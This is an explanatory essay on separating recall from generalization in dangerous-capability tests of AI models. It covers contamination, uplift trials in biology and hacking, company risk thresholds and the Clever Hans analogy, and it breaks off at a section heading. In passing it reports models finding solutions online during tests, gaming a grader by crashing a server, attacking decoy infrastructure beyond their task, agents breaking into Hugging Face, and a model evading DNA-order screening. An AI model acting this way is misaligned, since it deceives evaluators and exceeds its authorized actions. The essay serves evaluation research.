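# Separating retrieval from generalization in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

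## What retrieval, generalization and dangerous-capability tests are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI companies and outside testers run these evaluations before a model's release, and the results help decide which protections it needs. A model can pass by retrieval or by generalization. Retrieval means producing an answer that was in its training material, word for word or lightly adapted. Generalization means solving a problem that differs enough from its training examples that stored answers don't cover it. Both earn the same score, which makes the score hard to interpret.

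OpenAI ran into this difficulty in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on *ExploitBench* (2026), a hacking test that uses known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The test grades each attempt by how far it gets. According to *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), the levels range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

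The flaws were already known. Once a software flaw is public, its repair is usually public too, often with articles explaining it and sometimes with a working attack. A model trained on those pages might only have had to recall them. OpenAI cited contamination concerns and built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. In this test, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two "zero-days", flaws that were previously unknown.

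The perfect score could have come entirely from recall. The newer test is better evidence, but outsiders cannot check that all 20 flaws became public after Astra's training cutoff (the date after which nothing entered its training data), because OpenAI's announcement does not give that date. The two zero-days are the strongest evidence, because there was no published answer to recall.

Results like these inform decisions about release and safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on such systems when given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not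 rule out this level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later with stronger protections. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers at first.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, however, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Presumably the two groups used different targets or meant different things by "hardened".

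### How developers train and test a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until its predictions come close to what people wrote. Older models were trained mostly this way. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) recounts that newer "reasoning" models go through several training stages meant to teach them to work through problems. One such stage is reinforcement learning with an answer checker, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to three ideas: generate many attempts at a problem, evaluate them with an external signal such as a compiler or an exact-answer check, and make the successful reasoning more probable.

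Training with a checker rewards any solution that works, including ones nobody has written down, whereas training on text prediction rewards matching what people have already written. But a model trained with a checker on thousands of problems that resemble a test also has more near-answers to retrieve.

Evaluators measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. NIST, the US standards institute, says the tasks and the marking rule must reflect the evaluator's intent and be hard for the model to game. This is hardest to achieve for agents, which are models with tools such as a web connection or the ability to run code.

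The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used biology benchmark, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. Its developer, SecureBio, gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the questions were meant to have no answer on the internet, and that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. This makes it unlikely that the model simply copied published answers, but it may still have relied on similar material, since a troubleshooting question with no published answer can resemble many forum threads about failed cell cultures.

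### The scale from recall to a new method

Retrieval and generalization are two ends of a continuous scale. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can fall anywhere on it, depending on how the examiner poses the problem and what the solver has seen before.

| Step | The problem | What is enough to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100? | The stored answer, 5050, which stands beside this question on many web pages |
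| Paraphrase | A stack has 1 block in the top row, 2 in the next, and so on down to a row of 100. How many blocks are there? | The same stored answer, once the solver matches the new wording to the old question |
| Approximate retrieval | What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137? | Many similar worked sums, from which the solver can assemble 9453 without having seen this one |
| Recombination of known steps | What is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 4 nor 7? | Familiar moves in an order that no stored example supplies: 5050 − 1300 − 735 + 168 = 3183 |
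| New method | Sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, having never met a formula or trick for such sums | Discovery of the trick: pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs of 101 |

In the recombination problem, the solver starts from 5050, subtracts the sum of the multiples of 4 (1300) and the sum of the multiples of 7 (735), and adds back the sum of the multiples of 28 (168) because it has subtracted them twice. Textbooks teach each of these steps, so the difficulty is in recognizing which ones the problem needs.

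The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati coined the term "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) to describe how a language model produces answers. The model builds a probable continuation word by word, rather than indexing and fetching records as a database does. It can therefore combine pieces of many stored answers into a new one, or garble an answer it has seen. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it may have had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate studied lists of interview questions.

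Kambhampati went further and argued that approximate retrieval is all that language models do. GPT-4 solved about 30% of his group's block-stacking puzzles, and its performance collapsed when the group disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that ordinary planning software handles easily. This was good evidence about GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about models that developers have since trained with answer checkers, because part of his case was that nothing in the training of the time aimed at principled reasoning. He partly anticipated this reply, arguing that extra training on planning problems only converts planning into another memory task. That may be true of some models and some problems, but Astra's two zero-days are hard to place lower on the scale than recombination.

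The steps are not sharply separated. One answer is not enough to distinguish a model that has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 and multiplies correctly from one that blends remembered sums and happens to get the right number, because both will give 9453 for the sum of the integers from 1 to 137.

The pairing trick is centuries old, but it is new to a solver who has never seen it. Calling a problem "novel" therefore means little without saying whether it is new relative to the wording of the training examples, the facts in them, the methods in them, or everything that people know. The block question is new only in its wording. The sum to 137 changes one fact, the upper limit, and keeps the method. Astra's zero-days were facts that nobody had known before, but the techniques for turning them into an attack may have been standard. OpenAI did not specify whether they were.

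SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar case in biology. A version of the model without refusal training had to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. It succeeded against one commercial program on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Remembered knowledge can be dangerous even when it is not novel. OpenAI's Critical level mentions "novel strategies", but a new combination of published attack techniques would count as novel by one of these standards and not by another.

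### What researchers mean by memorization

Much of the research on memorization grew out of concerns that a model will leak private information, such as a phone number, or reproduce copyrighted text. This research offers two main definitions of memorization that are precise enough to use in measurements.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines extractable memorization. If a training passage consists of a k-token prefix p followed by a continuation s, then s is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given p and always choosing its most probable next token, produces exactly s. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable.

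In their experiments, the continuation was 50 tokens, about 25 words, and the sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the training data. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens. So failing to extract a passage is poor evidence that the model has not stored it. An exact completion also doesn't prove that the model memorized the passage. GPT-2, which had trained on a different text collection, completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%.

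A single attempt also doesn't reliably show whether a model can reproduce a text, because in realistic use the model picks among probable tokens with some randomness. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* and instead estimate the probability of getting the text over repeated attempts.

The terminology has changed since 2022. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) uses "discoverable" for text a model produces when prompted with the true training prefix, and reserves "extractable" for text that an attacker with less knowledge can obtain. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), only 35% of the discoverable passages were also extractable in this narrower sense, even after the researchers had generated several hundred billion tokens.

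Counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced for language models, compares models that trained on a text with models that did not:

memorization of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

To estimate it, they trained 400 small models on each text collection, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that every document was in the training data of some models but not others. They scored each model by the share of tokens it predicted correctly. The estimate was 0.65 for an announcement in capital letters. It was 0.04 for a stock-options notice written from a template, because models that had never seen this copy had seen others almost identical to it.

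Training hundreds of copies of a frontier model is not feasible. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. The metric is the probability of a continuation after its true prefix, divided by its average probability after random prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also fairly likely after other prefixes, so the ratio is low and the phrase counts as common rather than memorized. On the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the extraction test labels memorized did not count as memorized under this stricter test. The comparison with counterfactual memorization was small (50 text pairs, with a correlation of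 0.71), so the finding that the extraction test overcounts memorization is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Neither definition fits a capability test very well. Extraction detects only exact wording, so it misses a remembered answer that the model rephrases. Counterfactual memorization fits better, since the score in its formula could be whether the model solves a problem. But it measures the effect of one document at a time. If fifty web pages explain the same attack, deleting one changes almost nothing, so the measure is near zero even though the model retrieved the answer.

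### Four sources of a misleadingly high score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in the training data, or in material the model can access during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists the common routes into training data. Web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions restate the problems. Question sets for later stages of training imitate benchmark items, and some developers include the items on purpose. Deleting exact copies leaves translations and paraphrases in the data, so detection algorithms have to look for more than matching strings.

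Approximate retrieval can raise a score even without contamination, because newly written questions can still closely resemble hundreds of questions in textbooks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists it separately from contamination because a model can interpolate from similar questions without having the more general ability that the benchmark's designers wanted to assess.

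A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability under test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it more formally by dividing the features of the input into those relevant to the intended task and those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the standard example, a model learns to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds largely by checking for water in the background, so it fails on a landbird in front of a lake. In a multiple-choice test, the cue might be that the correct option tends to be the longest. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure. In a test of recognizing habitats, the water would be relevant. Psychologists met the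 problem long before it arose in computing, with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

Look-up means finding the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations for cases of it. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, some OpenAI models solved puzzles using solutions they found online. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once. This can happen even when the test is newer than the model. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman estimate that such successes make up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

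That figure is for models from 2025. In 2026 OpenAI took the hardest tasks from another hacking test and planted decoy targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

CAISI found a related problem, grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the grading rule without solving the task. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the task is to exploit a specific flaw in a server. In 4.8% of the logs, models instead overloaded the server until it crashed, and the automatic grader counted this as success.

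All of these damage construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. A test can also lack construct validity when nothing has gone wrong in the testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) limits its claim about the Virology Capabilities Test to practical virology knowledge, and only for text questions, since 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used require images. The score doesn't measure the ability to produce a virus, which also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. SecureBio fills part of the gap between knowledge and this ability with multi-step computer tasks and long conversations between its own biologists and the model.

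### Low scores from models that have the ability

The opposite error is a low score from a model that could have done the task. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Because infants under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, Jean Piaget concluded that they do not understand it still exists. According to Mitchell, many later researchers think that infants do understand this but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. When Mitchell's group gave AI models visual puzzles about coloured grids, some models stated the intended rule correctly but drew the wrong grid because they got its dimensions wrong.

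Refusals are a common cause of misleadingly low scores in dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on high-concern human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers can therefore understate what a model knows. SecureBio also reports scores on the answered questions alone, although these may not be typical when nine in ten are missing. A better remedy is to test a version of the model without refusal training. On the DNA-screening task, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused, while the version without refusals set a new record.

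A misleadingly high score can delay a release or restrict legitimate users unnecessarily. A misleadingly low score can lead to a dangerous model being released to the public without the protections it needs. That risk is a reason to act when the evidence cannot yet rule out a capability, as OpenAI did in August.

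## When remembered knowledge is dangerous by itself

How a model got its answer matters for some threats and not for others. Suppose someone with little training asks how to grow a dangerous virus, and scientists have already published the procedure. A model that recites the procedure correctly helps that person as much as one that worked it out, so a finding that the model only memorized its answers is not reassuring.

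A model can't rely on recall alone to design a biological agent that nobody has made before. No training document contains the design, so the model has to generalize, or at least combine known steps in a way that no document does. If it scores well on design tests because it remembers the answers, those scores are poor evidence that it could design a new agent.

In hacking, recall alone can do real damage because many organizations are slow to install security patches. An attacker can use a flaw that has been public for months, and if a model can reproduce a working attack from memory, the attacker doesn't have to write one. Finding an unreported flaw takes more than recall, though not everyone would call the resulting attack novel. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) reserves "novel" for attacks that don't resemble any known attack. OpenAI's Critical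 level does not require novelty in that sense.

AI research is the least clear case. A model that advances the field has to produce results that are not in any paper. But much of the daily work is writing training code, running experiments and fixing bugs by standard methods, and a model that did only this could still speed up a laboratory considerably.

### How the companies word the distinction

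The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates known threats from new ones. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. Critical therefore does not always require a new threat. OpenAI summarized High as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical as opening unprecedented ones.

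It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep this distinction in the next version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new version was on the way. The breach was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The distinction was presumably still in force on September 1, because OpenAI linked to its announcement of the 2025 version when it classed Astra as Critical.

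Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets the novel threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, all the way from design to use, for a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists. Anthropic revised the novel threshold in May 2026 to more closely fit the threat it was worried about.

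Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, sets one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without separating known threats from new ones. A model reaches that level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A dangerous model therefore counts as dangerous however it gets its answers, but the level gives no separate warning that a model can design something new. It may also exclude well-funded teams of the kind Anthropic has in mind.

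For AI research, both companies partly avoid the question by looking at results. Anthropic has two criteria: a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, and a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Google's lower level applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. Google may judge this from records of its own progress as well as tests, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. A model can't memorize the answers to a measure of actual progress, but such a measure shows acceleration only once it is under way.

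The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This gap matters more in practice than the known/new wording, and closing it requires putting numbers on "meaningful" and "significantly".

### Uplift and what to compare it with

The usual number is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what other tools would give:

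uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with other tools)

If 30% of people complete a task with the model and 22% complete it with a search engine, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Some studies report a ratio instead, here 30/22, or about 1.4. The two measures can give very different impressions when success is rare. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase but only 0.4 percentage points.

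Small uplifts are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 22% success rate at the usual significance level. No published trial in a biology laboratory has come near that size.

The choice of "other tools" can change the result. OpenAI's High level uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google compares with no generative AI. The AI company Reflection used a much more demanding comparison for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from another company, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result.

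Suppose 29% of people in the example could already complete the task with some public model. The new model then has an uplift of 8 points over a search engine, which is relevant to how dangerous AI has become. Its uplift over what people already had is only 1 point, which is relevant to what this release would add. Google allows for what a release would add when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But if a developer relied on that alone, ten releases in a row could each add 1 point without any of them looking alarming.

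### What the biology trials found

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to a trial author's account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.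 They had to find their own procedures and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. Nine successes are too few to show much in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

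The individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a 13.5-point difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was larger and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Those models are now well behind the best, and the researchers caution against treating their result as a worst case.

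Trials on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was above the experts' average.

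The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the two trials together as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is probably right, but the trials also differ in what they count as success. In the laboratory, a correct answer is equally useful whether the model remembered it or worked it out. On a benchmark, a novice can score higher by copying an answer the model remembered, but this doesn't show that the model could help with a real problem. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online.

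A larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group used a pre-release model from the start, and another used only the internet. A third planned with the internet on one day and revised the plan with the model on another, so the researchers could separate the model's help in making a plan from its help in improving one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

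Amazon's study found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without providing material uplift over the internet. The study did find material uplift in the radiological scenario, and Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters until it no longer exceeded the limits. But the bar for material uplift was high. An improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. A model that helped a lot with new plans but not with revisions would have passed as safe. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success were never tested.

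### How much recall adds to a search engine

If a fact is easy to find, people without the model can find it too, so a model that recalls it should add very little uplift. One of the eight benchmarks in the computer trial, a long virology problem, fits this argument. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those with models had no advantage, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the part of the work where models help most. But the comparison is flawed because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

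A novice needs more than information to carry out a procedure. They also have to choose among conflicting procedures and work out what went wrong, and a model may help with this faster than a search engine, even when every fact it uses is public. In the laboratory trial, participants with models succeeded in cell culture about six days earlier than those without. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. In the computer trial, having a model increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, although the uncertainty was large (6 to 67 points). It had no clear effect on how much independent research people did. Yet more participants rated information retrieval as the most useful kind of help (25%) than error detection (12%).

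The evidence that models help is better for speed and troubleshooting than for choosing the right materials. In the laboratory trial, participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right ones about as often. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

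Troubleshooting also makes it harder to separate retrieval from generalization. Even when everyone follows the same published procedure, the reason an experiment fails depends on the person's equipment, materials and mistakes. A model that can only recite will therefore be less useful once something goes wrong, even if the threat is decades old.

### What a high score means for each kind of threat

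What a high score means therefore depends on how the model got it and on what kind of threat the test is about.

| | Known threat | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The model retrieved the answers** | A real warning if the model is correct and people could not easily get the same help elsewhere. The next step is to measure uplift. | Mostly a false alarm. The answers to a test of novelty were already in the training data, so the test has to be redone with problems that are new to the model. |
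| **The model generalized** | A stronger warning. The model can probably adapt a procedure to the user's situation and help when it fails. | The most serious result. The model may be able to help create something for which nobody has prepared a defense. |

"Retrieved" in the table means that the model recalled relevant knowledge. A model can also score high by using a shortcut, such as the answer-length cues that can inflate scores on WMDP-Bio (a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge). Such a score is not evidence of either kind of threat, because the model may not know the answer.

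When recall alone is dangerous, protection consists largely of stopping the model from sharing what it knows or keeping hazardous documents out of its training data. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how the first protection can fail. SecureBio tested the model on requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. An early variant, with OpenAI's external filters turned off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

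For new threats, the evaluator needs to measure novelty itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one attempt, EUREKA-Bench, which requires the model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy separately from its novelty, which is sensible because a method can have either quality without the other.

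### Why failing a test does not make a model safe

Developers also use test results in the other direction, to argue that a model is safe because it fails. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls these inability arguments and observes that developers were relying mainly on them at the time. The reasoning has this form:

1. If the model could cause the harm, it could do the test task.
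2. The model cannot do the test task.
3. Therefore, the model could not cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to support them. A team of experts lists the ways that people could use the model to cause harm, then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that the model would have to be able to do to help with them. The model must still fail at these tasks after developers have trained it specifically on them.

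Suppose evaluators use unfamiliar variants of a task to test whether a model can generalize. The model might answer 90% of questions about a published procedure correctly, but only 20% after the evaluators change the equipment and the problems that arise. The 20% is the more relevant figure for a new threat, but it understates how much the model could help someone follow the published procedure. That person needs the knowledge behind the 90%, even if the model only memorized it. The premise that a model must be able to do the test task to help cause the harm is therefore false in this case. Similarly, GPT-4 did far worse on block-stacking puzzles when they were disguised, but it could still solve as many ordinary ones.

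An inability argument about a known threat should therefore include a test of the known procedure in its original form. The argument is much stronger if the model gets that wrong too, even after training on it. If the model gets it right, the developer can still argue that the uplift is small, but that is a different argument and needs a comparison group.

The second premise can also fail, because a model may do badly for one user and well for another. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this on a threat that was not yet public. Scientists were about to publish a report on the dangers of "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Before it came out, Esvelt asked twelve biologists who did not know its conclusions to predict what would happen if someone released such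 bacteria. Ten used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used web search alone.

On a 100-point scale, the biologists with Claude averaged 28.5 and the two without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36. Claude misled many of the biologists who used it by asserting that the bacteria would starve. But when Esvelt, who had worked on the report, questioned the same model while trying not to give anything away, its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored only 5 under the same questioning. Esvelt may have given hints unintentionally, and this is a case study of twelve people and one threat. Still, a test with only the twelve biologists would have suggested that Claude could not reason about the threat at all.

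Esvelt proposes four stages. A first-stage model cannot reason about a new threat. A second-stage model can do so with someone who already knows of the threat. A third-stage model can reveal it to an expert who doesn't know of it, and a fourth-stage model can reveal it to anybody. A second-stage model adds little danger, since the user already has the idea. Reaching that stage is an early warning, though perhaps a short one, because a new model could skip a stage.

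New threats are also a problem for inability arguments, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues accept this in their template for hacking. They would test whether a model can carry out conventional attacks before release, but for novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety argument if something new appears. This is reasonable if the company can withdraw or restrict the model, but much less reassuring if anyone can download its weights (its learned parameters), because the company cannot take those back.

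### The cost of each mistake

A company can misread a high score in two ways, both harmful but not equally so. It may underestimate known threats by dismissing the score as memorization, or overestimate new threats by ignoring contamination.

Unneeded protections use computing power and restrict legitimate users. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its hacking threshold, partly because automated defenses could adapt if someone stole the model, and because stricter security would slow innovation. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security despite the drawbacks.

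Underestimating is usually the worse error. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss from releasing such a model unprotected, and C the cost of protections that would prevent the loss. The protections are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C. If L is 100 times C, they are worth having at any probability above 1%, even if the company is far from certain that the model generalizes.

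Estimating L is the hard part, because uplift in a trial does not translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

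## Ruling out simpler explanations, as animal researchers do

An animal can't describe how it solved a problem, so animal researchers have to infer this from its behavior. Over more than a century, they have developed a method of looking for a killjoy explanation, a simpler account of an impressive performance, and then running an experiment in which the simpler account and the impressive one predict different results. Researchers can use the same method to find out why a model scored well on a dangerous-capability test.

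### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping the answers with his hoof. The obvious simpler explanation was that his owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, was signalling to him. But Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of tricks. The commission had looked only for deliberate signals and for accidental signals of the kinds trainers already used, so it did not claim that Hans could think, though many people drew that conclusion.

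The psychologist Oskar Pfungst and two colleagues began more careful experiments that October. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports how they eliminated one explanation after another.

| What changed | What happened | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| The owner was away | Hans still answered correctly | The owner was signalling on purpose |
| The questioner did not know the answer | At most 10% of answers were right, compared with 90–100% when the questioner knew | Hans was working out the answers |
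| The questioner only thought of a number, without saying or whispering it | Hans still answered correctly | Hans was responding to the sound of the question |
| Large blinders hid the questioner | 6% of answers were right when Hans could not see the questioner, and 89% when he could | The cue came through a sense other than sight |
| The questioner held his breath or breathed on the horse | It made no difference | The cue was the questioner's breathing |

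Hans wore the blinders whether or not he could see the questioner, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how an incomplete control can mislead. Hans kept trying to peer around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those right, compared with 24% when he clearly could not see the questioner. Von Osten counted the uncertain trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing, which made it look as if Hans was right about half the time without any visible cue. An evaluator who blocks a few websites and then assumes that a model had no access to the answers could make the same mistake.

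Pfungst found the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Hans failed when questioners suppressed these movements. When Pfungst made them on purpose, he could get Hans to tap any number he liked. This showed that the cue was also enough to produce the behavior, which made the killjoy explanation much stronger.

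### Chimpanzees that memorized the test

Hans needed a person to give him each answer, so he is more like a model that looks answers up. Three chimpanzees that D. N. Farrer trained in the 1960s are a closer analogy to retrieval from training. In their matching task, the animal saw a sample picture and had to choose the same picture from a row of four. The chimpanzees seemed to learn this, but when Farrer (1967) left out the sample, they still chose correctly.

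*Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) explains how this was possible. Farrer had used only 24 problems, and each row of four pictures always had the same correct answer. The chimpanzees had memorized which picture to choose in each row. Shuffling the order of the problems made no difference, but the chimpanzees did worse when Farrer faded out parts of the display or replaced the symbols with their mirror images.

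Bruner and his colleagues found the same thing in monkeys. Of 21 monkeys trained in much the same way on 40 problems, 11 memorized the answers and 10 learned to match. Both groups took about as many trials to learn the task, so neither scores nor learning speed distinguished them. In other versions of the experiment, monkeys often relied on memory when they could and matched otherwise. Language models probably often mix the two as well. A model that scores 80% may have recalled some answers and worked out others, so it can be more useful to ask which problems it solved by recall than whether it "really" has the ability.

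### Morgan's Canon and its critics

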